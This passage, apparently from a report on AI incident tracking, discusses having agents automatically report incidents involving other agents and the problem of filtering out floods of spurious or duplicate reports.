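Automated reporting could supply more records. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that agents could report incidents involving other agents, and warns that systems would need to filter out floods of spurious reports. Accurate reports could overwhelm a database too, since a thousand copies of one agent that saw the same failure could file a thousand nearly identical reports within minutes.
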